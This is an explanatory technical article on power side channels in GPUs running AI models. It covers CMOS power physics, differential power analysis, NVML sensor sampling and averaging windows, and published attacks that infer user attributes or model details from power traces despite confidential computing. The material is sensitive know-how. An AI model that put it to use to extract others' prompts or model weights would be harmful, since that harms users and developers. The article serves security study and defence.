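# Power side channels on GPUs that run AI models, and what confidential computing leaves exposed

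## Background: GPUs, side channels and confidential computing

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once. Most large AI models run on GPUs, sometimes on thousands of them together. A GPU's power draw varies with the work it does, so someone who records it can learn something about that work without access to the GPU's memory. Fu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). They ran a language model in one partition of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, after the model had processed text by invented authors. A separate program under an ordinary user account, with no access to the text or the model's memory, read the power draw of the whole card every 20 milliseconds. The researchers used those readings to estimate the ages of 60 authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3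 years for always guessing the median.

That leak is small, and extracting it took more than five minutes of repeated runs per author. The researchers also knew the model beforehand. The A100 is one generation older than NVIDIA's first GPUs with full confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that keep a customer's code and data from the owner of the machine. Cloud customers now pay for those protections to guard models and prompts that a power trace might expose, so it matters whether the protections cover power side channels.

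### How a GPU runs a language model

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and a sequence of layers that combine the weights with an input. Software first cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which every layer then transforms. The work reaches the GPU as kernels. A kernel is a function that the server's main processor, the CPU, launches on the GPU, where thousands of threads execute it in parallel. Each layer takes several kernels, and most of the arithmetic in them is matrix multiplication:

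$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for one token, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $y$ is the result. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a small test model with eight layers, 168 million weights and 1,024 numbers per token. Passing one token through a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix takes about a million multiplications. Each multiplies a weight, which the developer may want to keep secret, by a value that depends on the prompt, which the user may want to keep secret.

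A GPU answers a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode it generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token needs comparatively little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory. The server stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each past token at each attention layer (a layer in which a token uses information from the tokens before it). This KV cache saves the GPU from processing the whole prompt again for every new token, and it grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. Some recent models, including the one in the A100 test, replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the conversation.

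A server usually groups requests into a batch, so that one kernel multiplies the same weights by many users' data. A single power reading then covers the work for everyone in the batch. Under continuous batching, a waiting request replaces a finished one between two decoding steps.

In an ordinary model, the number of multiplications depends on how many tokens there are and hardly at all on which words they stand for. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the words can also affect this number. In each MoE layer, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the GPU runs only the experts that at least one token in the batch needs. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, the model in the A100 test, assigns six experts to each token in each layer. If two sequences in a batch use the same six at some step, the GPU runs six groups of multiplications, and if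 they share none, it runs twelve. One person's conversation can therefore change how long the whole batch takes. Fu and colleagues based their age estimates on this difference in duration, which appeared in the power record as an earlier or later drop to idle.

Training uses the same layers and adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the model's error, and an optimiser step, which adjusts the weights. This cycle repeats at fairly regular intervals throughout training.

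Operators can also divide one GPU among several customers with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which splits the compute units and memory into separate instances. In the A100 test, the model had an instance with three compute slices and 40 of the card's 80 gigabytes. MIG does not split the power reading. NVML, NVIDIA's software library for reading a GPU's state, returned the figure for the entire card, called the parent power. Fu and colleagues confirmed that a process without administrator rights could read it from inside a container that held only a one-slice instance. *PAGE404* (2026) describes another leak between instances, through memory-access counters that all instances on NVIDIA's GH200 share. These counters let one tenant fingerprint another's language model and measure the length of its inputs and outputs.

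### Side channels and the history of power analysis

A side channel is a physical or behavioural trace of a computation, such as its duration, power draw or radio emissions, that reveals something its owner meant to keep secret. Governments worried about such traces early, and the United States spent considerable money on TEMPEST, a classified programme against electromagnetic leaks. Power analysis became public in June 1998, when Kocher (1998) announced in *Differential Power Analysis*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, that his company, Cryptography Research, had tried the technique on a large number of smart cards (plastic cards with a small chip inside) and found every one vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun later reported in a paper, also titled *Differential Power Analysis*, that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

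An attacker can measure a chip's power use by putting a small resistor in series with its power input and recording the voltage across it. Sampling at 5 megahertz gives 5,000 readings from a one-millisecond operation. By 1999, a device that sampled at 20 megahertz cost less than $400.

In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the trace largely by eye. A trace of a smart card running the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a once widely used cipher, shows its 16 rounds as 16 repeating shapes. RSA, a public-key cipher, leaks more, because a straightforward implementation squares for every bit of the secret exponent and also multiplies only where the bit is a one. If squarings and multiplications look different in the trace, the attacker can read the key from it. A fairly simple defense is to write code whose sequence of operations does not depend on the secret.

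Differential power analysis works even then, because the values themselves affect the power slightly. The attacker records many encryptions, say $m$ of them, with their outputs, and picks one bit inside the cipher that depends on the output and on only six bits of the key. For each of the 64 possible values of those six bits, the attacker computes what the chosen bit would have been in every encryption, sorts the traces into two piles accordingly, and subtracts one pile's average from the other's:

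$$\Delta[j] = \frac{\sum_i D_i\,T_i[j]}{\sum_i D_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-D_i)\,T_i[j]}{\sum_i (1-D_i)}$$

$T_i[j]$ is the $j$-th reading of trace $i$, and $D_i$ is the predicted bit, one or zero. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. With the right guess, the difference spikes wherever the chip handled that bit. Kocher and colleagues measured one such spike at about 40 microamperes. It was several times smaller than the ordinary variation in the current at that moment, but it stood out after 10,000 traces.

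This is so damaging because the attacker can solve the key in pieces. DES has about 7 × 10^16 possible keys, normally far too many to try one by one. But solving eight groups of six bits takes only 64 guesses each, or 512 in total, and a quick search finds the remaining eight bits. Correlation power analysis, a later variant, predicts a power level for each trace instead of sorting the traces into two piles. Researchers have since applied it to neural-network weights.

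This reasoning applies beyond ciphers. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) stated in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that power measurements of computers and microchips in general contain information about the operations and the data. A GPU is still a much harder target than a smart card. The cards ran at a few megahertz and did one thing at a time, whereas a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and each contributes only a tiny part of the total power. Power readings may also be far less frequent. The A100 gives one every 20 milliseconds, while a 5-megahertz sampler takes 100,000 in that time.

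### What confidential computing promises

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but while a processor is working on the data, whoever controls the machine can normally read it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind the term, defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment". This means that the hardware sets aside an area that the rest of the machine can neither read nor alter, and a remote customer can check what is running there.

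NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how confidential computing works on a rented GPU. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The operator can start and stop the CVM but cannot read its memory. Server processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology provide CVMs, and each CVM has its own temporary encryption key. When the GPU starts in its confidential mode, CC-On, the driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret key. The customer then requests attestation, and the GPU returns a signed report on its identity, firmware and configuration. The customer's software compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA, and the GPU accepts programs only after this check succeeds.

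From then on, all data passing between the CVM and the GPU is encrypted with 256-bit AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals tampering. The CVM typically places the encrypted data in a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that anyone on the host can read but not decrypt without the key. The GPU copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it. With a suitable CPU, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists confidential computing as a feature of three GPU generations: Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin.

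The GPU computes on unencrypted data because matrix multiplication needs the actual numbers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory at run time. The GPU protects that memory with access controls instead of encryption, blocking requests from outside. Its circuits carry out the same multiplications on the same values as they would with confidential computing off, so raw computing speed stays about the same. Measuring power requires access to neither the encrypted link nor the protected memory, and the white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the mode defends against.

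### Who can watch, and what can leak

Four kinds of observer come up in the literature, and they differ a good deal in what they can reach.

Another tenant has an account or a partition on the same machine but no special rights, and depends on what the operator's software exposes. In practice that means NVML or its command-line counterpart, nvidia-smi.

The host's administrator controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Administrators can also use the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which lets operators manage the hardware remotely. According to Gu and colleagues, confidential computing assumes an adversary who can use all of these. Its main promise is to shut out the administrator, so a leak to the administrator is more serious than a leak to another tenant,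 which cloud operators already try to prevent.

Someone with physical access, such as a technician, needs no software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a current probe that fits around a cable, over the auxiliary supply lines of an NVIDIA H200. The probe responds to changes in the current at up to 30 megahertz.

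The invited inspector is a newer idea. If governments agree to limit the training of powerful models, somebody has to check that an operator's GPUs run only declared work. This reverses the usual roles, because the operator, who controls the software, is the one with something to hide, and the inspector owns the probe. Kimpson tested this arrangement on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. Inspectors may not get close enough to individual GPUs, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers metering an entire facility's power supply, though its evidence comes from simulated traces.

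At the coarsest level, an observer may learn whether a GPU is training a model, serving one, doing unrelated computation or sitting idle. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 models in training and in inference, along with 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated these classes with 97% accuracy, although some deliberate attempts to disguise a workload lowered its detection rate. The next level of detail is the model's architecture, meaning its family and the number and size of its layers. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Energon, that used NVML's power and temperature readings, without administrator rights, to recover the family and main dimensions of a transformer (the standard design for language models).

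Anyone with a model's weights and architecture can run it, so the weights are usually the developer's most valuable secret. Recovering them requires telling apart individual numbers, as Kocher did with the bits of a key. The remaining target is users' data, which includes the prompts, the replies and anything that can be inferred about the person behind them. A leak of this data harms people who had no say in where the model runs. How much detail an attacker can recover depends heavily on the hardware. Fu and colleagues recovered single facts from the histories of invented users on a small test board running at 10 megahertz, with direct access to its power supply. On the A100 they recovered a user's age to within several years.

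## Why a GPU's power draw depends on its work and its data

GPUs, like nearly all modern processors, consist of CMOS circuits. In these circuits, transistors connect each wire either to the supply voltage, which stands for a one, or to ground, which stands for a zero. A wire and the transistor inputs attached to it behave like a tiny capacitor. Changing the wire from zero to one draws charge from the supply, and changing it back drains that charge to ground. A wire that keeps its value uses almost no energy. Adding this up over a whole chip gives the standard formula for power:

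$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{static}}$$

Here $C$ is the total capacitance of the wires and transistor inputs, $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the number of clock cycles per second. The activity factor $\alpha$ is the share of $C$ that the supply charges in an average cycle. Some textbooks count both charging and discharging, and add a factor of one half. The term $\alpha C V^2 f$ is dynamic power. Static power, $P_{\text{static}}$, comes from current that leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches, and it grows with temperature.

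The chip's capacitance is fixed, and the GPU's power management sets the voltage and clock frequency, so a program and its data affect power mainly through $\alpha$. The instructions determine which circuits receive new inputs, and the values determine which wires in those circuits change. A multiplier that receives the same two numbers every cycle adds little to $\alpha$, while one that receives new random numbers each time adds a lot.

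Data can also affect $V$ and $f$ indirectly. If a high $\alpha$ pushes the GPU to its power limit, the GPU lowers its clock and usually its voltage too. Because the formula squares the voltage, cutting both by 10% reduces dynamic power by about 27% (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The same calculation then takes longer, so part of the information about the data appears in the length of the power trace instead of its height.

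### Activity leakage and operand leakage

Activity leakage is a difference in power caused by the GPU carrying out different operations, or a different number of them. Operand leakage is a difference in power caused by the values the GPU processes while the sequence of operations stays the same. Two runs can be compared by listing every instruction the GPU executes in each, with the size of every matrix but not the numbers inside it. If the lists match, any consistent difference in power between the runs is operand leakage. If they differ, the runs show activity leakage, usually with some operand leakage as well.

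Power differences caused by activity tend to help attackers find the boundaries between a network's layers, while those caused by operands tend to help them recover individual weights. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), simple power analysis can reveal layer boundaries, and differential power analysis can extract weights or bits of the input.

A longer prompt causes activity leakage because the GPU processes more tokens during prefill, so its power stays high for longer. When an ordinary model processes two different prompts of the same length, an observer of the prefill phase has little except operand leakage to tell them apart. Any difference in power between multiplying 3 by 15 and multiplying 3 by 16 with the same instruction is operand leakage, because only the data has changed.

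A matrix with many zeros can cause either activity leakage or operand leakage, depending on the software. A sparse routine stores and multiplies only the non-zero entries, so extra zeros reduce the number of operations, which is activity leakage. The standard dense routine multiplies every entry, including zeros, so if it draws less power on a matrix full of zeros, that is operand leakage. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found no sign that the A100 switches off its multipliers when a zero arrives. They also noted that a sparse routine may finish sooner but draw more power while it runs, because every number it handles is non-zero.

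The hardest case to classify is an MoE router that picks different experts for the same public tokens because of a private value in the model's memory. This is activity leakage because the GPU runs more groups of multiplications for some private values than for others, though the private cause makes it look like operand leakage. In the A100 test by Fu and colleagues, a reference batch always took 1,920 groups. Replacing one of its 16 sequences with a private conversation added 209 to 465 groups, although every sequence received the same public tokens. If the router had only swapped one expert for another and sent each the same number of tokens, the GPU would have run multiplications of the same size on different weights, leaving only operand leakage and perhaps small differences in memory access.

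Code with a fixed schedule, which does the same work for every input, removes only activity leakage.

### A worked example with two bytes

A register, a small piece of storage inside the processor, might hold the 8-bit number 15, which the next instruction replaces with either 14 or 16. The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones its binary form contains. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many of their bits differ, and therefore how many bits of the register have to flip when one replaces the other.

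| New value | Binary form of 15 | Binary form of new value | Hamming weight of new value | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 00001111 | 00001110 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 00001111 | 00010000 | 1 | 5 |

Replacing 15 with 16 in a register flips five bits, while replacing it with 14 flips only one. Hamming weight alone wrongly predicts more switching for 14, because 14 has more ones than 16. It predicts the switching correctly when the register starts at zero, because every one in the new value then requires a flip. For other starting values, Hamming distance is the better model.

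As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that each bit has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁴ farads), the voltage is 0.8 volts and the clock runs at 1.5 gigahertz. If the register alternates between 15 and 16, each of the five changing bits charges once every two cycles, so $\alpha$ is 5/16 and the register draws 24 microwatts. If it alternates between 15 and 14, $\alpha$ is 1/16 and it draws 4.8 microwatts. The difference, about 19 microwatts, is roughly one twenty-millionth of the 400 watts that a large GPU may draw. It is visible on an ordinary power reading only if millions of bits across the chip behave the same way.

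A secret weight affects power draw through the results of multiplications. Suppose an observer knows that the inputs are 15 and then 16, and the GPU writes the two products to the same register one after the other. With a weight of 1, the products are 15 and 16, and five bits flip. With a weight of 3, they are 45 and 48, and four bits flip. With a weight of 7, they are 105 and 112, and three bits flip. Correlation power analysis (CPA) relies on such differences, summed over many inputs. Inside a real multiplier the relationship is less regular, because flipping some input bits causes more switching than flipping others.

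### How far values alone change a GPU's power

Bhalachandra and colleagues measured how data affects power draw on A100 GPUs in the Perlmutter supercomputer. They multiplied pairs of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices with the same routine and changed only the contents. When each matrix repeated a single value, the GPU drew about 239 watts. When the entries were random, it drew about 398 watts, 67% more and close to the card's 400-watt limit. In the same comparison, a 64-core AMD server processor drew 158 and 188 watts, a gap of 19%.

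A further test showed that changes between successive values affected power draw more than the values themselves. Bhalachandra and colleagues filled half of each matrix with random numbers and half with zeros. When they finely interleaved the two, the GPU drew as much power as with fully random matrices. It drew less when they kept the two in large separate blocks of rows or columns.

Those tests used 64-bit numbers, which are common in scientific computing. AI models mostly use shorter formats and run on tensor cores, circuits specialised in multiplying small blocks of numbers. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, covered these too, testing four combinations of number format and circuit on a 300-watt A100. They used 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, a size at which the GPU did not consistently slow itself down. Changing the matrices' contents changed the power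 by up to 38%, while the running time for each format stayed constant to within microseconds, so this operand leakage occurred with hardly any change in timing. The trends were consistent when they repeated some of the tests on an H100 and on the older V100.

Gregersen and colleagues found that sorting a matrix reduced the power draw, even though sorting only places similar numbers next to each other and doesn't change the numbers or their total Hamming weight. Power fell further when small values in one matrix were multiplied by small values in the other. Across all their tests, power tended to be lower when the multiplied values had similar bits or low Hamming weights, but not consistently. They hypothesized that bit flips cause the differences and still planned to test this.

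Evidence from newer GPUs is thinner. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports a difference of up to 100 watts between constant and random data in tests of the H100 and H200, whose maximum power is 700 watts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues found the effect by accident on the B300, a Blackwell GPU, while comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). One way seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster, but the difference arose because the two test programs had loaded different weights.

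Tao and colleagues then timed otherwise identical multiplications with different weights. A call that grouped eight multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with zeros, a reduction of 39%. For one large multiplication, the reduction was 21%. A plausible explanation is that zeros cause less switching, which lets a GPU near its power limit keep a higher clock. But they recorded neither power nor clock speed in this test, and each figure is the median of five calls in a single run. They had no evidence that the GPU skips multiplications by zero, but without a record of the instructions, they could not rule out a difference in software. It is therefore unclear whether the timing difference is operand leakage in the strict sense.

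All of these figures compare artificial matrices, and the largest gaps involve contents that no trained model has. More realistic changes had much smaller effects. Gregersen and colleagues found that changing the spread of normally distributed values did not significantly change power draw, and on the B300 the grouped call took only 2% longer with uniformly distributed weights than with normally distributed ones. Two trained models of the same shape, or two prompts of the same length, would probably differ in power draw by far less than the 159 watts that separated constant and random matrices on the A100.

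### Why one value is hard to see

The usual measure of how visible a leak is, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares two variances:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{signal})}{\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

The signal is the part of the power reading that depends on the secret, and the noise is everything else that varies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a secret has two equally likely values whose power draws differ by $\Delta$, the signal's variance is $(\Delta/2)^2$.

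On a GPU, much of the noise comes from other calculations. The A100 has 3,456 units for 64-bit arithmetic. Each takes in 192 bits per cycle, for two numbers to multiply and one to add, so 663,552 input bits may flip each cycle. If each bit has an independent 50% chance of flipping, about 332,000 flip in an average cycle, with a standard deviation of about 407. The difference between one flip and five in the example above is about a hundredth of that standard deviation. The resulting SNR is roughly 1 in 41,000, even without counting the noise from memory and the rest of the chip.

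A slow sensor also adds many cycles together. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100's peak speed in 16-bit formats as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which assumes the GPU can skip half the work on sparse matrices. Without that shortcut, the peak speed is half as high, and the GPU performs about ten trillion multiply-and-add steps in 20 milliseconds. The board's capacitors and the sensor's own filtering smooth the power trace further.

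Parallel work can also add to the signal. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads of a warp often multiply the same weights by different inputs. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this to analyze radio emissions from a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with an NVIDIA GPU. In their target, 16 results depended on the same weights at the same moment. They predicted the bit flips for all 16 and added them up, rather than modelling one and treating the other 15 as noise. This method requires knowing the inputs.

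Batching makes it harder to recover one user's data from a GPU's power draw. Suppose 32 users share a batch and each user's data changes the power by a similar, independent amount. The other 31 users' data then acts as noise, so the SNR for any one user is at most 1/31, even with a perfect sensor. Laboratory tests often avoid this problem. In two leakage tests on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, Horvath and colleagues put 32 or 128 copies of the same input in a batch, so all the copies contributed to the same signal. A busy server would normally batch different inputs together.

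Timing also varies because the GPU's scheduler does not always run a given warp in the same clock cycle, so the same operation can appear at different points in different traces. On the Jetson, Horvath and colleagues got a clearer signal with a moving average over three to five cycles. Clock speed can also change with the workload, and the RTX 4090 raised its clock from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz when the batch grew from 32 to 128. In a separate stress test of B300 GPUs at their power limit, Tao and colleagues saw the median clock fall from 1,174 to 960 megahertz as the multiplications grew larger. Static power also rises as a chip warms up, and readings can differ between identical machines. Gregersen and colleagues sometimes saw a shift of up to 10 watts when they moved the same test to another virtual machine, which they attributed to manufacturing differences between GPUs.

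### What averaging can and cannot remove

An observer who can make the GPU repeat a calculation can average the traces. If random noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each trace and is independent from one trace to the next, the noise left in the average of $N$ traces is

$$\sigma_N = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The signal stays the same size, so the SNR grows in proportion to $N$. Suppose a secret changes the power by 1 watt and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 watts.

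| Traces averaged | Noise left | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 W | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 1 W | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 W | 25 |

Halving the noise by averaging takes four times as many traces. For the four flips on the A100, reaching an SNR of 1 would take about 41,000 traces, and an SNR of 25 about a million. Published attacks on GPUs involve similar numbers of traces. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one metre from the RTX 4090, behind glass, and averaged 500 recordings for each of 4,000 inputs, two million in all. This averaging reduces random noise about 22-fold.

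The time this takes depends on what the observer has to repeat. Repeating a one-millisecond kernel ten thousand times takes ten seconds, while repeating a one-second request that many times takes almost three hours.

Averaging removes only noise that changes between repeats. If the GPU repeats the same calculation on the same data, its other multipliers also process the same numbers each time, and their contribution stays in the average. To separate it from the signal, the observer has to vary the other data while keeping the secret fixed. Kocher did this with smart cards by recording thousands of different encryptions under one key. The traces also have to line up in time, or averaging blurs the signal along with the noise.

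Slow drift does not average out either. If the GPU draws 10 watts more in the afternoon than in the morning, averaging a thousand afternoon traces will not remove that offset. The usual remedy is to alternate the measurement with a control run and subtract one from the other, which removes any drift that affects both equally. Fu and colleagues did this on the A100 by pairing every measurement with an all-reference batch.

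They also made the difference itself larger. In one test, the model processed the same eight tokens on 32 copies of a stored conversation, so the extra expert work accumulated. That work delayed the drop to idle by about 1.1 seconds on average, long enough for more than 50 readings taken 20 milliseconds apart.

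## How GPU power is measured, and how fast

In the A100 test, Fu and colleagues requested a power reading every 20 milliseconds, but the card's sensor probably updated only about every 100 milliseconds. If so, about four in five readings repeated an earlier one, and the average delay they measured, 1.1 seconds, covered about eleven distinct values instead of more than 50. The 100-millisecond figure comes from Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), who tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements*. Someone with a meter on the card's power cable could take thousands of distinct readings in 1.1 seconds, but would first have to open the server.

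### From the socket to the transistors

In a data centre, grid power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges outages with batteries, and then through a power distribution unit (PDU), which shares it among the servers in a rack. Each server's power supply converts it to direct current, often at 12 volts. Regulators on the GPU's circuit board then lower the voltage to roughly 1 volt for the chip. For the same power, the current rises as the voltage falls. A card that draws 600 watts takes 50 amperes at 12 volts, and the same power at 0.8 volts would be 750 amperes.

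A meter measures the total power drawn by everything downstream of it. At the rack, that includes every server's processors, fans and network cards. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) examined a rack power distribution unit (PDU) that gave one reading a second. Commercial meters for a whole computer give 1 to 10 readings a second.

Sensors on a server's motherboard can measure the power of its main components separately. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, studied such sensors on two supercomputers with AMD processors, where they refresh every 100 milliseconds. On one machine, two of the four processors in each server shared their supply with a network card, which added about 30 watts to their readings. A constant 30 watts is easy to subtract, but a component on the same supply whose draw varied would leave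 noise in the readings.

The BMC also collects server-level readings. Engineers call this path out-of-band because it bypasses the server's operating system, and an operator can use it without running anything inside a customer's virtual machine. Ji and colleagues queried a BMC 1,000 times a second, although its sensors may refresh much less often.

A GPU on a plug-in card draws up to 75 watts from the motherboard's PCIe slot and the rest through one or more cables, so a complete measurement needs a sensor on each. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter that does this with less than €100 of components. One sensor module sits between the cable and the card, and a modified riser (an adapter between the slot and the card) diverts the slot's power through two more. Each module measures voltage as well as current, because the supply voltage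 shifts under load.

One way to measure the current is with a shunt resistor, the small series resistor used in the first attacks on smart cards. A Hall sensor responds to the magnetic field around the wire, so it needs no electrical contact. The Rogowski coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used on the H200 also works without contact, but it cannot measure a steady current.

Most recent NVIDIA GPUs have built-in shunt resistors. Yang and colleagues took several cards apart and found the resistors between the power connector and the regulators. On an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, each resistor was 5 milliohms, so 12 amperes would produce 60 millivolts across it. A monitoring chip measures this voltage and a small microcontroller processes it. NVML therefore reports the power entering the whole board, including the memory's power and the regulators' losses.

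The last place to measure power is beside the chip, with a probe on the board's capacitors or a regulator's output. Fu and colleagues had this direct access to the supply on their small test board. On a production GPU, that would require removing the cooler or modifying the board, which is hard without interrupting the service.

### How capacitors and regulators smooth the current

When a GPU starts a large multiplication, the extra current comes first from capacitors next to the chip. Their voltage sags slightly, and the regulators respond by drawing more from the 12-volt line, which in turn drains larger capacitors in the server's power supply. Each stage passes on slow changes and absorbs part of the fast ones. The frequency up to which a circuit lets changes through is its bandwidth. In the simplest smoothing circuit, with a cut-off frequency $f_c$, a fluctuation at frequency $f$ shrinks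 to this fraction of its size:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_c)^2}}$$

Ji and colleagues put the control bandwidth of a GPU's regulators at tens of kilohertz. If the cut-off were 20 kilohertz, a fluctuation at 5 kilohertz would keep 97% of its size and one at 2 megahertz would keep 1%. A 200-watt swing repeated at every cycle of a 1.5-gigahertz clock would shrink to about 3 milliwatts. Real regulators behave in more complicated ways, but this smoothing is why a faster probe on the power cable does not recover single clock cycles.

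Changes in a GPU's power draw at a few kilohertz reach its supply cable. Ji and colleagues wrote a program that switched a GPU between intense arithmetic and near-idleness, ran it on six NVIDIA models and recorded the current and voltage on each card's 12-volt supply lines. The fastest swings they list range from 1.5 kilohertz on the RTX 2080 to 6 kilohertz on the RTX 4090, both gaming cards. Among the data-centre GPUs, the V100 reached 3 kilohertz and the A100 reached 5 kilohertz, with an amplitude of 135 watts. On the RTX 3090, the swings lost amplitude above 5 kilohertz, which Ji and colleagues attributed to the limited speed of the card's power management and regulators.

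They designed that program to produce large, regular swings, and an ordinary workload would seldom be so regular. In a second test, they built the switching into the training of GPT-2, a small language model. The frequencies were lower, between 1.2 and 3 kilohertz, but the amplitudes were larger, at 215 watts on the A100.

Much of this detail disappears further from the GPU. On a test network of three workstations with six GPUs, Ji and colleagues compared the spectrum of the current at successive points, with and without the switching program. The workstations' power supplies weakened the high frequencies most, and the PDU changed little. The UPS also weakened high frequencies but strengthened those between 200 and 700 hertz. A meter upstream of a UPS therefore records a blurred copy of the GPU's activity plus slower fluctuations that the UPS produces from some of the fast ones.

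Software can add to the smoothing on Blackwell and later GPUs. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* documents smoothing profiles that only an administrator can change.

### Bandwidth, averaging window, refresh interval and polling rate

The "speed" of a power measurement can refer to four different numbers. Bandwidth limits which changes reach the sensor. The averaging window is the time each reported value covers, and the refresh interval is the time between new values. The polling rate is how often a program requests a value.

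PowerSensor3's current sensors respond to changes at up to 300 kilohertz, and its voltage sensors at up to 100 kilohertz. A microcontroller reads eight sensors in turn, which takes about 8 microseconds, averages six rounds and sends out a new set of values every 50 microseconds, or 20,000 sets a second. The electronics could go faster, but the USB connection could not carry the data. At this rate, the meter can in principle follow fluctuations below 10 kilohertz, because reconstructing a regular fluctuation takes more than two values per cycle.

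Polling faster than the refresh interval adds no information about power, though it shows more exactly when the value changed. McDaniel and colleagues describe three stages that run independently: the sensor takes a measurement, the driver publishes it, and a program reads the last published value, so a program's request does not trigger a new measurement. Ji and colleagues list NVML at 450 readings a second, but on a GPU that refreshes ten times a second, each value would appear about 45 times in a row. A program that polls more slowly than the value refreshes misses some values.

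A long averaging window removes fast changes even when the refresh interval is short. If a sensor averages evenly over a window of length $W$, a fluctuation at frequency $f$ shrinks to this fraction:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f W)}{\pi f W}\right|$$

A fluctuation that repeats 2.5 times a second keeps 99% of its size when power is averaged over 25 milliseconds, but only 13% when it is averaged over one second. At 5 kilohertz, averaging over 25 milliseconds leaves at most 0.3%, so the A100's 135-watt swing would show up as less than half a watt.

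The variation that remains after averaging can still be misleading. If a load repeats every 101 milliseconds and the sensor refreshes every 100, each new reading falls at a slightly earlier point in the load's cycle. The readings then show a slow wave, with a period of about ten seconds, that does not exist in the GPU's actual power draw. Yang and colleagues observed this effect, called aliasing, when they ran a load with a period of roughly 100 milliseconds on an A100 and saw the reported power drift up and down.

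### What NVIDIA's built-in sensor measures

Yang and colleagues used that kind of distortion to find out how the sensor works, because NVIDIA's documentation is vague. They first found the refresh interval by running a load that changed every few milliseconds and timing how long each reading stayed the same. The median interval was 20 milliseconds on the V100 and 101 milliseconds on the A100. To find the averaging window, they switched a load on and off at intervals that did not match the refresh interval, and simulated sensors with windows of different lengths until one reproduced the readings. They checked the method on cards in their own laboratory against an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second.

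The table gives their results for the most immediate reading that each GPU offers.

| GPU | New value every | Each value averages over | Share of run time sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200 | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

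On the A100 and H100, the two most common data-centre models in the study, the sensor measures power for only a quarter of the run time. When Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times in 325 milliseconds on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor measured. The sensor's cycle starts when the GPU boots, and a user cannot synchronise a program with it.

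An eavesdropper can therefore miss short events. A 30-millisecond burst that starts at a random moment falls entirely outside the A100's window 45% of the time, and the window never covers all of it. Repetition helps because the burst falls at a different point in the cycle in each run. The chance of missing it in every one of ten independent runs is about 0.03%. Yang and colleagues used the same idea to improve energy measurements. Their results on the A100 varied by as much as 30% from trial to trial for a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds. Pausing for 25 milliseconds at four or eight points in the series reduced the variation to below 5%.
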